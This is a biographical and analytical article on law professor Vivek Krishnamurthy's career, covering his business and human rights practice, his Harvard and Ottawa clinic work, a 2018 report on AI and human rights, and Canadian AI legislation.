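# Vivek Krishnamurthy: From Business and Human Rights Lawyer to Technology Law Professor

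## Legal training and human rights advice to companies at Foley Hoag

Vivek Krishnamurthy is a lawyer and law professor who works on technology, international law and human rights. After training in Canada, England and the United States, Krishnamurthy advised companies at the law firm Foley Hoag and then taught in technology law clinics at Harvard, Ottawa and, since August 2023, Colorado. A law clinic is a law school course in which students do legal work for clients under a lawyer's supervision. Such clinics often write amicus briefs, which are written arguments to a court from someone who is not a party to the case. Krishnamurthy also co-wrote a 2018 report on AI and human rights and has sat on government advisory bodies in Canada and Colorado.

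The dates below come from Krishnamurthy's own curriculum vitae of 13 April 2026.

| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | BA, economics and political science | University of Toronto |
| 2004 | MPhil, international relations | University of Oxford |
| 2008 | JD (law degree) | Yale Law School |
| 2008–09 | Law clerk to Justice Morris Fish | Supreme Court of Canada |
| 2010–14 | Associate | Foley Hoag |
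| 2014–19 | Clinical and teaching posts, mostly in the Cyberlaw Clinic | Harvard Law School |
| 2016–18, 2022–24 | Board member | Global Network Initiative |
| 2017–18 | Visiting lecturer | University of California, Davis |
| 2018–19 | Counsel | Foley Hoag |
| 2019–23 | Professor and director of the technology law clinic CIPPIC | University of Ottawa |
| 2023– | Associate professor and director of the technology law clinic TLPC | University of Colorado |

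Some directories credit Krishnamurthy with a PhD, but the curriculum vitae shows none.

### Training in law and international relations

Krishnamurthy went from Toronto to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, then to Yale, and edited comments for the *Yale Journal of International Law* among other student posts there. The journal published Krishnamurthy's first substantial scholarship in 2009, soon after the year at the Supreme Court of Canada.

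In *Colonial Cousins*, Krishnamurthy asked why the supreme courts of Canada and India had both begun to enforce principles not expressly written into their constitutions. To keep the comparison manageable, he counted only principles that a majority of the court had recognised and that judges would enforce. Both courts recognised the rule of law, federalism, democracy and judicial independence. The Canadian court also recognised respect for minorities and the separation of powers, while the Indian court recognised secularism. Both had used these principles to strike down legislation, which critics in both countries called opportunistic and illegitimate.

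The note claims that any court interpreting a new constitution has to supplement the text with its own principles, as the United States Supreme Court did in its early decades. It also claims that the Canadian and Indian lists look alike because the principles are fairly bland and both constitutions draw on the same postwar ideas.

The remaining claim is more interesting because it distinguishes two doctrines that sound almost identical. Canada's constitution is hard to amend, so unwritten principles let it change without a formal amendment. In the 1998 reference on Quebec's secession, the court in effect added a secession clause that the text lacked. India's constitution is easy to amend, and there the doctrine limits amendments. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the Indian court held that Parliament may not use an amendment to undermine the constitution's "basic structure". The argument explains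 the courts' behaviour better than it justifies it, since a critic could accept that every young constitutional court does this and still think they shouldn't.

Those principles bind governments because judges enforce them. Much of Krishnamurthy's later work deals with companies and countries that no single court can reach, and the Oxford degree is relevant to that work. In Colorado Law's interview *Getting to Know Prof. Vivek Krishnamurthy*, Krishnamurthy said that international relations scholars study how norms govern conduct even when they are not legally binding. Krishnamurthy described developing such norms for unregulated spaces as an idea behind much of the professor's own scholarship and a technique used in clinic projects. Foley Hoag had been advising companies on such norms for a decade before Krishnamurthy joined as an associate.

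### Foley Hoag's practice

The firm's corporate social responsibility practice began in 2000, when Gare Smith joined. Smith had overseen the code of conduct for Levi Strauss's worldwide operations and had earlier been a senior human rights and labour official at the US State Department. In a 2006 interview with CCBJ, a journal for company lawyers, Smith and a colleague described the clients as mostly brand-name multinationals. Clients included the BP-operated oil pipeline from Baku to Ceyhan, clothing and footwear companies that bought from factories in Asia and Latin America, drug companies and banks. The lawyers drafted codes of conduct, assessed projects for human rights risk, monitored compliance and helped in crises. They also worked for the World Bank and for governments.

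Smith openly acknowledged the commercial motive, saying that a boycott or a hostile press campaign can hurt a share price faster than a lawsuit. The lawyers also advised oil and gas companies on how to avoid and answer claims under the Alien Tort Claims Act, a US statute that foreigners have used to sue over abuses abroad. The practice could therefore push a company to behave better and also help it defend itself against people who accused it of behaving badly.

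Bodine (2012), in *Case Study*, described a practice that attracted clients easily but needed to explain what it offered that consultancies did not. Regan and Hall (2016), in *Lawyers in the Shadow of the Regulatory State*, asked 29 lawyers in the field a similar question about what law firms offer. They found that advice on human rights was easiest to give where the client might face legal liability. Where a standard was not binding, lawyers could still warn about reputation or point out that the standard might later become law. But only a small elite of lawyers knew the field well, and even they had no consistent way of advising on it.

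In September 2011, Foley Hoag announced in *Author of U.N. Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to Join* (2011) that John Ruggie would join the practice as a senior adviser while keeping his chair at Harvard. Ruggie had until then been the UN's special representative on business and human rights, and he would help multinationals apply the principles he had just written.

The practice later changed its name from Corporate Social Responsibility to Global Business and Human Rights. *COVID and Human Rights* (2020), on humanrightsdefenders.blog, reproduces a Foley Hoag article from April 2020 that still uses the old name. Krishnamurthy now uses the new name for both of his periods at the firm, whereas his University of Ottawa profile and a 2017 speaker biography from BSR, a sustainability consultancy, use the old one. Chambers, a guide that ranks law firms, places the practice in the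 fourth band of its global table for business and human rights law.

### The UN Guiding Principles and due diligence

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles in June 2011, after six years of development. Under them, states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies must respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims need access to a remedy. No international court enforces the companies' responsibility. Regan and Hall note that it is not binding, though the UN describes it as not voluntary either. Companies may have to meet it to get financing, because the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, wrote it into its standards for clients and makes it a condition of its loans.

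The company's main tool is human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for the harm its business does to people's rights. For example, a mobile phone operator might plan to enter a country whose government has shut down networks before. The operator should already have published a policy committing it to respect human rights. It then assesses the harm it might do or become involved in, which means talking to people at risk, such as journalists or opposition groups, as well as to its own engineers.

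Next, the operator acts on what it has learned. It might insist that every shutdown order arrive in writing, and give one senior person the power to challenge orders. It tracks whether the procedure works by counting orders and asking users how they were affected, and it reports publicly on what it did. It repeats the process when the law, the government or the network changes. If the operator cannot deal with every risk at once, it deals with the most severe first. If it has caused or contributed to harm, it must help put that right.

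The obvious weakness is that the company runs the process and largely decides what outsiders see. Many campaigners wanted a treaty instead. *The Past as Prologue?* (2014), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, recounts how Ecuador proposed one in September 2013 with the support of about 600 non-governmental organisations. A sharply divided Human Rights Council voted in June 2014 to open negotiations. Earlier attempts, dating back to the 1970s, had failed against business opposition.

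### An associate's work with telecoms companies

Krishnamurthy had spent part of the summer of 2007 at Foley Hoag as a student. *Curriculum Vitae*, an older version of the record, lists the offices as Washington and Boston and divides the associate years between the human rights practice and international litigation and arbitration. Neither version names a client or a case from the firm, so we can't infer what Krishnamurthy worked on from Foley Hoag's well-known disputes.

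The public record of Krishnamurthy's work at Foley Hoag consists of talks, most of them about the internet. In May 2012 he spoke at a human rights and technology conference in Rio de Janeiro about lessons from other industries, a subject his colleagues knew from years of work on pipelines and garment factories. In October 2013 he took part in a panel on the first two years of the Guiding Principles.

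The best-documented episode is a November 2012 session at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy, in Baku. During the 2011 uprising in Egypt, telecoms companies had obeyed government requests to restrict their networks and send out pro-government messages. *A Plan for Rights-Respecting Telecoms* (Internet Governance Forum, 2012), the organisers' proposal for the session, explains that panellists from legal, campaigning and investor backgrounds responded by writing a Telco Action Plan. The proposal names either Krishnamurthy or a colleague, Sarah Altschuller, as the firm's speaker. Krishnamurthy's own list of talks includes the panel.

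The advocacy group Access published a ten-step plan for telecommunications companies, and Foley Hoag confirmed in *Advocates Seek Human Rights Commitments From Telecommunications Companies* (2012) that its practice had given input. Under the plan, a company should carry out due diligence, try to keep its network running at all times, presume that it will refuse government requests to restrict users, and accept independent assessment. The presumption of refusal is demanding for an operator licensed by the government making the request.

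Members of a new industry group, the Telecommunications Industry Dialogue, received the plan. According to the campaigning network APC, a representative of the Nordic operator TeliaSonera accepted at the Baku session that every company has a duty to respect human rights. Foley Hoag reported in *Telecommunications Companies Release Guiding Principles on Freedom of Expression and Privacy* that eight companies in the group, including Vodafone and Orange, later adopted their own principles on privacy and free expression. It is unclear how much the plan influenced those principles, or how much of the plan Krishnamurthy drafted. Foley Hoag published its post on the plan without naming an author.

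### The Global Network Initiative

The eight companies also announced a two-year partnership with the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a body of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics. GNI assesses how its member companies handle government demands that affect privacy and free expression. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were the first companies to agree to its principles. Allison Hope, who ran GNI's secretariat for 18 months, called their agreement a tremendous success but said the failure to sign up the big telecoms companies was a disappointment.

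In broad outline, an outside assessor examines the company's policies and procedures, then looks at how staff dealt with particular government demands, such as an order to hand over a user's messages or block a page. The assessor reports to GNI's board, where all four groups have seats. The board decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to apply the principles, with improvement over time. Because the board is judging effort, a company can pass despite having made bad decisions in individual cases.

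Krishnamurthy joined that board in 2016, while at Harvard, served until 2018, and worked on a new framework for the assessments in 2018–19. According to the older curriculum vitae, GNI needed one because its membership had grown to include device manufacturers and telecoms operators. A test for an email provider does not fit them well, because an operator runs cables and masts under a national licence and a handset maker may hold few messages.

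Krishnamurthy lists this work among clinic projects, although Krishnamurthy had returned to Foley Hoag as counsel in 2018 to work on human rights and on privacy and data security. Krishnamurthy also held a Harvard lectureship that year. Krishnamurthy served a second board term from 2022 to 2024 and has sat on GNI committees for assessment and policy. This involvement makes Krishnamurthy well informed about GNI but hardly detached from it.

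Critics object that companies can decline to join and that the public never sees the full reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and early member, resigned in October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance. It argued that secrecy laws kept member companies from speaking openly about what the government had made them do. Those laws also keep assessors from reviewing any order that a company may not disclose.

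GNI has acknowledged that legal limit. It argues that companies would not open live files to outsiders without confidentiality, and that the board members who judge the results include human rights groups and investors as well as companies. It also publishes a summary of each round. Its argument about access has some force, since few other outsiders see such files. But its answer is less useful to a user in a particular country who wants to know what an operator did with one order.

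### Who answers for a cloud customer's abuse?

By 2022 Krishnamurthy was in Ottawa and could write about corporate responsibility without a corporate client. *With Great (Computing) Power Comes Great (Human Rights) Responsibility* (Krishnamurthy, 2022) applied the Guiding Principles to cloud computing, which is the renting out of processing power and storage over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell it both as infrastructure that customers set up themselves and as platforms with ready-made tools for jobs such as transcription or face recognition.

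One of the article's cases involves LEO Technologies, a Californian company that sells American prisons a system called Verus for monitoring inmates' telephone calls. Verus stores the recordings in Amazon's cloud, and an Amazon tool transcribes them so that officials can search them by keyword. One county jail system ran more than 10,000 hours of calls through it each month. An Alabama prison facing a lawsuit over its conditions used the system to look for evidence that would help its defence, though some other searches may have had a proper purpose, such as disrupting gangs.

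Under the Guiding Principles, Amazon's responsibility for that harm depends on whether the company caused it, contributed to it, or is only directly linked to it through a business relationship. A cloud provider causes harm by its own acts, for instance by misusing data that customers have entrusted to it. Here LEO built the system and prison officials ran the searches, so Amazon did not cause the harm.

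The line between contribution and a direct link is much harder to draw. Ruggie had described a continuum on which a company's position depends on how much it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how well it tried to reduce the damage. Krishnamurthy also gave weight to how specific the product is. Platform providers, which sell specific tools such as transcription, have more reason to foresee abuse than sellers of raw computing power, so they are more likely to count as contributors.

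Most of the facts in the article seem to place Amazon closer to contribution. Its tool was central to the practice, it had endorsed LEO as one of only 35 partners in public safety and disaster response, and it had not responded to the press report that exposed the practice. Krishnamurthy did not conclude that Amazon had contributed, because experts disagree on what the terms mean. Carnegie Endowment's *Restricting Exports of Cloud Services to Human Rights Violators* (2022) similarly reports that the international community has no clear way to assess the part cloud services play in customers' abuses.

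Amazon's duties depend on whether it contributed to the harm or is only directly linked to it. If it contributed, it must end its own contribution, press LEO and the prisons to deal with the rest, and help provide a remedy. If it is only directly linked, it must still try to prevent or reduce the harm, but others have the duty to remedy it. In both cases it must use its leverage, meaning its power to change what the customer does. Amazon has plenty of leverage, since LEO would have to reprogram much of Verus to move to a competitor. For example, Amazon could make continued service conditional on a ban on searching calls for material to use against prisoners who sue.

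Krishnamurthy also wanted providers to act before a scandal. They could reserve risky tools for vetted customers, adopt the "know your customer" checks that banks use against financial crime, and monitor usage for warning signs. A drawback of monitoring is that providers have to watch everyone more closely to find abuse.

Due diligence also does not guarantee a particular outcome. Google said it had carried out such a review before it decided to put a data centre in Saudi Arabia. Krishnamurthy, who disclosed that he had taken part in advocacy over that decision as director of CIPPIC, could not establish what Google had considered. The article also leaves open who should compensate or otherwise make amends to people harmed through cloud services, such as the prisoners in the Verus case.

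## The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic and the 2018 report on AI and human rights

Krishnamurthy left Foley Hoag in 2014 for the Cyberlaw Clinic at Harvard Law School. His curriculum vitae lists four Harvard titles: clinical instructor (2014–17), assistant director of the clinic (2016–17), clinical attorney (2017–18) and lecturer on law (2018–19). In 2017–18 he was also a visiting lecturer at the University of California, Davis, where he taught business and human rights. He taught a course on advising organisations about technology law at both Davis and Harvard.

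The Cyberlaw Clinic (2018) says it provides free legal services to clients "at the intersection of technology and social justice". It belongs to the law school but works closely with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which published several of Krishnamurthy's research reports. One person could therefore both represent a client in court and write policy research with the centre's staff.

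In 2015 Krishnamurthy's projects included analysing cybercrime bills in the Caribbean and sub-Saharan Africa and writing a brief for two American civil liberties groups. Later he studied how police and intelligence agencies in six countries used devices that imitate mobile phone masts. He also advised medical researchers who wanted data from fitness trackers, and a start-up designing predictive software for law enforcement.

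### The Microsoft Ireland case

The best-documented project began with a US warrant of 4 December 2013 for the contents of a Microsoft email account. According to *Against Data Exceptionalism*, a 2016 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, Microsoft handed over the account data it held in the United States but refused to produce the emails on its servers in Dublin.

The government relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute that lets investigators get customers' messages from online services. Microsoft argued that a warrant under the Act could not reach Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft was an American company and could retrieve the emails from California. In 2016 a federal appeals court sided with Microsoft. The law professor Orin Kerr thought the ruling also removed the Act's privacy protections from data held abroad, so that companies could disclose it voluntarily.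 Gidari (2016), in *My Dissent from Professor Kerr's Opinion*, read the ruling more narrowly, as deciding only that the warrant had no force outside the country.

When the case reached the Supreme Court, the clinic represented Joseph Cannataci, the UN special rapporteur on the right to privacy. Cannataci had no stake in the account at issue. He was leading talks on international rules for government access to data and did not want the Court to pre-empt them, so the brief supported neither side.

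Krishnamurthy wrote the brief with a clinic colleague, Mason Kortz, and was counsel of record, the lawyer who answers to the Court for a filing, though his admission to practise before the Court was still pending. In a statement published by the University of Malta, Cannataci thanked research groups there and at Groningen for contributing. Both parties consented to outside briefs, and the Cyberlaw Clinic filed this one on 13 December 2017. Students normally do much of a clinic's research and drafting, but the cover names only the two lawyers, so we can't tell what students contributed.

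*Brief Amicus Curiae of U.N. Special Rapporteur on the Right to Privacy*, by Krishnamurthy and Kortz, focused on why the location of data is a poor guide to whose law applies, without taking a view on what the statute meant. A cloud provider may split up an account and keep copies in several countries, and its software moves them automatically. Often nobody knows where the account holder lives, or where the data is until someone retrieves it.

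A state might claim authority because the data or the user is on its territory, because the provider is based there, or because the provider can control the data from there. Ireland could match the American claims, since an Irish Microsoft subsidiary controlled the servers and Microsoft could retrieve the emails from Ireland. If the dispute had concerned goods on a ship, the Court could have turned to the law of the sea. Krishnamurthy returned to that comparison in later work on sovereignty over the internet.

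The brief asked the Court to rule as narrowly as possible. A broad victory for the government would leave the United States little reason to negotiate with other countries, while a rigid rule based on location might make negotiation look hopeless. Foreign courts would also study the reasoning, and a government with weaker privacy protections might use it to demand data held in America. Cannataci preferred an international agreement. Under his draft, a state would apply for an "International Data Access Warrant", and retired judges from the member states would check the application against human rights standards.

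That modest request was difficult to satisfy because the Court still had to decide whether Microsoft must produce the emails, and a very narrow opinion would have left providers unsure how the law applied to other accounts. Ireland, the European Commission and New Zealand's privacy commissioner also filed briefs supporting neither party, according to a copy of the court docket on Certpool. By contrast, Privacy International's *United States v. Microsoft Corp. (Law Enforcement Cross-Border Data Access)* describes a brief from that group and 26 other organisations and scholars that openly challenged the government.

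The Court never ruled on the question because Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, weeks after the date set for oral argument. The law requires companies to produce data in their possession, custody or control wherever they keep it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. On 17 April the Court declared the case moot, with nothing left to decide.

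Politicians had settled the matter, as Cannataci wanted, but Congress acted alone and took the government's side on the main question. The Act also covers foreign governments' access to data in the United States. Cannataci had called an earlier proposal for such access constructive but doubted its privacy protections. Bilgic (2018), in *Something Old, Something New, and Something Moot*, criticised the Act on privacy grounds and proposed a multilateral treaty instead.

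### Evidence in another country

Krishnamurthy had written about the underlying problem almost two years before the brief. *Mutual Legal Assistance in the Digital Age* illustrates it with a theft in New Delhi. The suspect and the victim are both Indian, but an American company controls some of the evidence, and the Indian police can't simply order the company to produce it. Instead, India sends a request to the US government, usually under a mutual legal assistance treaty. American officials review the request, get a US court order, collect the data from the company and send it to India.

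In *Cloudy with a Conflict of Laws* (2016), Krishnamurthy argued that this system, which developed in the jet age to move evidence across borders, does not fit the way companies deliver cloud services. The treaties depend on territory, while a provider's headquarters, servers and customers may all be in different countries. National laws can then conflict directly. Lawfare's *Preliminary Thoughts on Cross-Border Data Requests* gives the example of an American provider that stores a British user's email in the United States. British law might require the provider to hand over the email while American law forbids it.

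Krishnamurthy partly blamed the United States for the problem because its laws, companies and institutions had made access harder for other governments. The United States had run into the same difficulty in the Microsoft case. He proposed that it lead the reform while recognising other governments' legitimate interests. He only outlined this solution, and the brief's proposal for an international warrant was more specific.

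*Against Data Exceptionalism* argues that data does not need special treatment, because other assets are also intangible, easy to move and easy to divide, and courts can weigh states' competing interests in data as they do in other conflicts of law. The article also argues against a global treaty. Its objection to building a new international institution is serious, but when courts weigh interests case by case, a provider cannot know in advance which of two conflicting orders to obey.

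### The 2018 report and its method

In September 2018 the Berkman Klein Center published Krishnamurthy's most substantial work on AI from his Harvard years. *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (Raso et al., 2018) examined how AI was affecting rights in six fields. Krishnamurthy wrote it with Filippo Raso, Hannah Hilligoss, Christopher Bavitz and Levin Kim, and puts his own share at 30%. The Canadian government sponsored the project, with support from staff at its foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, which had drafted its own paper on AI, human rights and foreign policy. The authors stated that the views in the report were theirs alone.

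Governments were then discussing AI mostly in terms of ethics. France and India had each published a strategy paper of more than 100 pages that barely mentioned human rights. Raso and colleagues thought human rights law offered a firmer basis than ethics because states had already agreed to it.

Their method is to first establish the state of human rights in a field before AI is introduced, including whether victims can get a remedy, and then identify what AI changes. If AI makes a biased hiring process less biased, its effect is positive even though some bias remains. Without the first step, people may blame AI for old injustices or credit it with existing strengths.

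The changes can come from the training data, from designers' choices about what a system should optimise, or from the system's unforeseen interactions with the world. A company can examine the data and design before release, but it may miss the interactions even after release. The report also had little inside information to draw on, because companies treated their systems as trade secrets. It was based on desk research and inferences about the likely effects.

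The 2018 report leaves out self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which other researchers had studied more thoroughly. Privacy was at risk in all six fields, so the table shows the report's conclusions about other rights.

| Use of AI | Likely gains | Likely harms | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk scores | Liberty for low-risk defendants; public safety | Fair hearing; presumption of innocence; freedom from arbitrary detention | Equality |
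| Credit scores | Work, education and living standards, through access to loans | Free expression; association | Equality |
| Medical diagnosis | Life; health; patients' work and education | None singled out | Jobs in medicine |
| Content moderation | Safety; moderators' working conditions | Free expression | Discrimination |
| Hiring | None clear | Free expression; association | Discrimination; equal pay |
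| Essay marking | Education; living standards | None singled out | Free expression |

The least obvious harm is to freedom of association. In 2009 American Express cut a Black businessman's credit limit because other customers of shops he had used had poor repayment records. If lenders and employers treat everything as evidence, people may start to avoid certain places, groups or opinions.

### Criminal risk scores, step by step

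A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and courts use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In the baseline system, prejudice and tiredness can influence judges. Statisticians have tried since the 1920s to make the predictions more objective, but two officials filling in the same questionnaire may score the same person differently. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada noted that a tool developed on majority groups may not be valid for minorities. Courts were also poorly equipped to check how the older tools worked.

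Raso and colleagues cite an experiment that applied machine learning to bail decisions in New York City. It suggested that the city could hold 40% fewer people before trial with no increase in crime, or hold the same number and cut crime by 25%. The jails would also hold fewer Black and Hispanic people.

They contrast this with an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts used. COMPAS's predictions were correct about 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. Yet among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled 45% of the Black defendants high risk, compared with 23% of the white ones. Other researchers disputed ProPublica's methods.

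A score can be equally accurate for two groups by one measure and unequal by another. Suppose 50 of every 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in another. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who would not have reoffended. In the second it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, which is 10%. The report therefore warns that it may be almost impossible to satisfy several definitions of fairness at once.

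Raso and colleagues concluded that low-risk defendants would gain if the tools were more accurate than people. They could not say whether equality would improve, but they expected the right to a fair hearing to suffer, because defendants cannot easily challenge a secret formula or a result that nobody can explain.

That caution seems right. ProPublica compared Black defendants with white ones, not COMPAS with judges working without it, so we can't tell from its figures whether the tool made courts less fair. The New York study did compare an algorithm with judges, but as a proof of concept, not in a working court. In December 2018 Krishnamurthy and other colleagues published *Assessing the Assessments*, which the Berkman Klein Center describes as context for state and local officials considering such tools.

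### Findings and advice

Across the six fields, AI harmed privacy most. The authors judged that its effects on equality, free expression, association, assembly and work had also been more negative than positive so far. The same system could help some people and harm others. It could also be accurate but unfair. For example, software trained on a company's past performance reviews may correctly learn whom managers favoured.

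The report advised companies to carry out human rights due diligence before releasing a system and throughout its life. It cited the commitments of Global Network Initiative members as an example, though these cover only a small part of what the report examined. Small companies often did not know they had such responsibilities. Krishnamurthy had co-written a guide to users' rights for early-stage companies in 2016.

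The 2018 report recommends that governments encourage or require due diligence and consider making developers open their training data and results to outside reviewers. Governments should also be accountable for their own use of algorithms and provide remedies where company complaint systems fall short. The report also argues that democratic governments should make the decisions about who gains and who loses from AI, for example through unemployment.

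Remedies are the hardest part of this advice to carry out. If seven lenders reject an applicant and three accept, some of the seven may have discriminated. But the applicant has little reason to suspect it, and proving it would take expensive experts and access to secret software. When the harm is smaller and spread over thousands of people, perhaps nobody will bother to complain.

### Are human rights too vague for AI companies?

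The main objection to this approach is that the duties human rights place on companies are general and few people can enforce them. Van Veen and Cath (2018) reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the research institute Data & Society, that many people in AI doubted what human rights would add to their work. Others might see inequality and poverty as problems for states. Van Veen and Cath supported a human rights approach but accepted that its advocates still had to explain how it applied in practice.

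Raso and colleagues reasonably answered the charge of vagueness by pointing out that treaties, court decisions and official interpretations have given rights definite content over decades, especially the rights of criminal defendants. Krishnamurthy made a related case in an October 2018 essay titled *It's not enough for AI to be "ethical"; it must also be "rights respecting"*. The report's answer is weaker for economic rights. Raso and colleagues admit that a company whose product puts people out of work can't easily tell what the right to work requires.

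The authors largely conceded the point about enforcement. In Harvard Law School's *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence on human rights*, Raso said that the UN Guiding Principles define companies' obligations "regardless of national law", but no international court enforces those obligations. The report cites research on factory labour which found that private rules work best where public institutions are strong. In effect, it relies on governments to penalise companies that fail to meet human rights standards.

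Krishnamurthy returned to the subject in two 2021 book chapters. One, *AI and Human Rights Law*, appeared in a volume on Canadian law. The other, subtitled *A Contested Relationship*, appeared in a book for lawyers on legal disruption.

Later laws address some of the report's concerns with binding rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a high-risk category that includes many systems for criminal risk assessment, credit scoring, hiring and marking students. It also requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms to give reasons for removing posts and, in most cases, to hear complaints. Many others had raised the same concerns, so neither law is evidence that the report had influence.

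The report's description of the technology is more dated. In 2018 a language system trained to detect racist posts could not detect violent ones, and the report described software that could judge the validity of an essay as unlikely in the foreseeable future. It deliberately excluded artificial general intelligence. Today one general-purpose model can mark essays, screen job applicants and discuss a patient's symptoms.

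This makes the baseline harder to establish. Raso and colleagues noticed that developers could be too remote from their customers to foresee a product's effects, but they still assumed that each system would enter a particular field. The developer of a general-purpose model may have thousands of fields to consider, and someone asking a chatbot for advice at home may not be replacing any established practice. The method is easier to apply when a hospital or an employer adopts the model for a defined task, because the organization can compare the results with how its staff did the work before.

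## Directing CIPPIC in Ottawa and advising on Canadian AI and online safety law

The approach in the 2018 report depended on governments to make companies respect human rights. From 2019 to 2023, Krishnamurthy directed the Samuelson-Glushko Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC) at the University of Ottawa and advised the Canadian government in detail on what its technology laws should contain.

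CIPPIC opened in 2003 and describes itself as Canada's only public interest technology law clinic. It argues for the public interest before Parliament, courts, regulators and companies, advises clients for free, and explains technology law to the public. Two Berkeley academics, Pamela Samuelson and Robert Glushko, provided the seed money. According to the University of Ottawa's page *The Samuelson-Glushko Professor of Law*, the couple later gave $1 million over five years to create a professorship, whose holder also directs the clinic.

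Krishnamurthy began as an assistant professor and won teaching awards in 2021 and 2022. He received tenure in 2023 and left the same year for Colorado, where he is again on the tenure track.

### Records of children who died at residential schools

Much of CIPPIC's work under Krishnamurthy was reports and submissions on proposed laws, but it also had clients. From 2021 to 2023, it advised an organisation of survivors of Canada's residential schools, the boarding schools that took Indigenous children from their families. The group wanted government records that would help it identify and commemorate children who had died there.

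Krishnamurthy's curriculum vitae does not name the client or indicate whether it got the records. Its list of media appearances includes a March 2022 CBC News story, probably about the same work, headlined "Federal official blocked residential school survivor group's effort to identify missing children".

### The case against AIDA

On 16 June 2022 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-27, which combined a new privacy law for businesses, a tribunal to hear privacy appeals, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). AIDA would have been the first federal law on how companies develop and use AI. Most of its duties applied to "high-impact" systems, whose developers and operators would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias.

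In *Planned Obsolescence*, Liauw and Krishnamurthy (2023) compared AIDA with the European Union's draft AI Act and concluded that AIDA would be out of date from its first day. Melissa Liauw was a third-year law student at the clinic, and Krishnamurthy says he contributed half of the report.

AIDA covered only the private sector, not the federal government's own use of AI. Federal police and border officers have great power over people's lives, yet the main rule on their use of AI was a 2019 directive that a later government could easily withdraw. The directive had not stopped the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) from secretly using Clearview AI, a facial recognition tool built from photographs on the web. Liauw and Krishnamurthy wanted AIDA to cover government bodies whenever their use of AI put rights at risk. The Clearview case shows that the directive was too weak, but the RCMP had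 also broken the Privacy Act, so another statute might not have stopped it either.

The bill also left the definition of a high-impact system to regulations, which the government could write later. In a companion document of March 2023, the government argued that regulations would allow more precision, fit better with other countries' rules and be easier to update. It also wanted to avoid burdening the AI industry.

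Liauw and Krishnamurthy replied that companies could not tell whether the law covered them, and that a small business would have to consult three documents to find out. They proposed covering systems with a high or substantial impact on Canadians' rights. That wording is not much more precise, since a business would still have to guess what "substantial" means. Their request that Parliament write the criteria into the Act would have helped more. But the government had a fair point about updating, because regulations are easier to change than an Act. This point weakens their request, since the report's main criticism was obsolescence.

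The strongest objection was to how AIDA would be enforced. It gave enforcement powers to the industry minister, who could delegate them to a commissioner from the minister's own department. That department's job includes attracting investment and increasing Canada's share of world trade, so the regulator might have been reluctant to penalise a successful Canadian company. Liauw and Krishnamurthy asked for an independent AI regulator similar to the Privacy Commissioner, who reports directly to Parliament.

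They called this the European model, but the European board they described was an advisory body of officials from the European Commission and the member states. National authorities would do most of the enforcing. They also acknowledged that some critics thought the European draft was too prescriptive for general-purpose AI, and that others expected its technical standards to be weak.

### Testimony and the end of the bill

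Krishnamurthy had moved to Colorado by the time he testified on 26 October 2023. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023) shows that he devoted his opening statement to children's privacy, the subject of another CIPPIC report from that spring. He asked for three changes to the privacy part of the bill:

- Organisations that handle children's data should put the children's best interests ahead of their own commercial interests.
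- Products that children are likely to use should start with the highest privacy settings.
- Organisations should assess the risks whenever their use of data poses a high risk to privacy, which for children's data would mean almost always.

He also anticipated the constitutional objection that provinces set the age of majority. He argued that Parliament has often used its own powers to protect children in the marketplace, and that stronger provincial laws, such as Quebec's, could continue to apply.

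A member of Parliament asked Krishnamurthy about his 2022 article on cloud computing, which led him to discuss AIDA. He explained that the privacy part of the bill would govern the data that goes into AI systems, while AIDA would govern how people use the systems. He thought both needed care because small companies with few lawyers could now rent powerful tools with a credit card.

Krishnamurthy wanted AIDA to ban some uses of AI outright and to match its other duties to the level of risk. He called the European draft weak but preferred it because, in his account, it imposed requirements even on low-risk systems. His own report had described those requirements as only some transparency duties and voluntary codes of conduct.

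Another member asked whether stricter privacy rules would hold back innovation. Krishnamurthy answered that European law lets companies use personal data without consent when they have a "legitimate interest", and that as far as he knew this was the main way they got AI training data there. But European law attaches more protections to that exception than Bill C-27 did.

The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had by then promised amendments, including a list of high-impact uses. Michael Geist, a law professor at Ottawa who testified at the same hearing, complained that the committee had a description of the AIDA changes but not their text. Witnesses were therefore commenting on an old bill. Geist was also puzzled that the list treated search and social media algorithms like AI in health care or policing.

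The promised list partly addressed the complaint about definitions, which many others had also made. The government seems to have conceded less on the other two points. In *The Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2024), a brief written after Krishnamurthy left, CIPPIC still asked for an independent commissioner and for the law to cover federal institutions.

Other critics thought Canada should not be following Europe at all. In a paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank, Sookman (2024) agreed that experts had widely criticised AIDA but advised Canada to wait and follow the United States and Britain. That would have kept Canada's rules close to those of its largest trading partner but left the gap that worried CIPPIC.

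AIDA died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued, ending the session and any unfinished bills (Attard-Frost, 2025, *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*). None of the changes Krishnamurthy had sought in Bill C-27 became law through that bill.

### The 2021 online harms proposal

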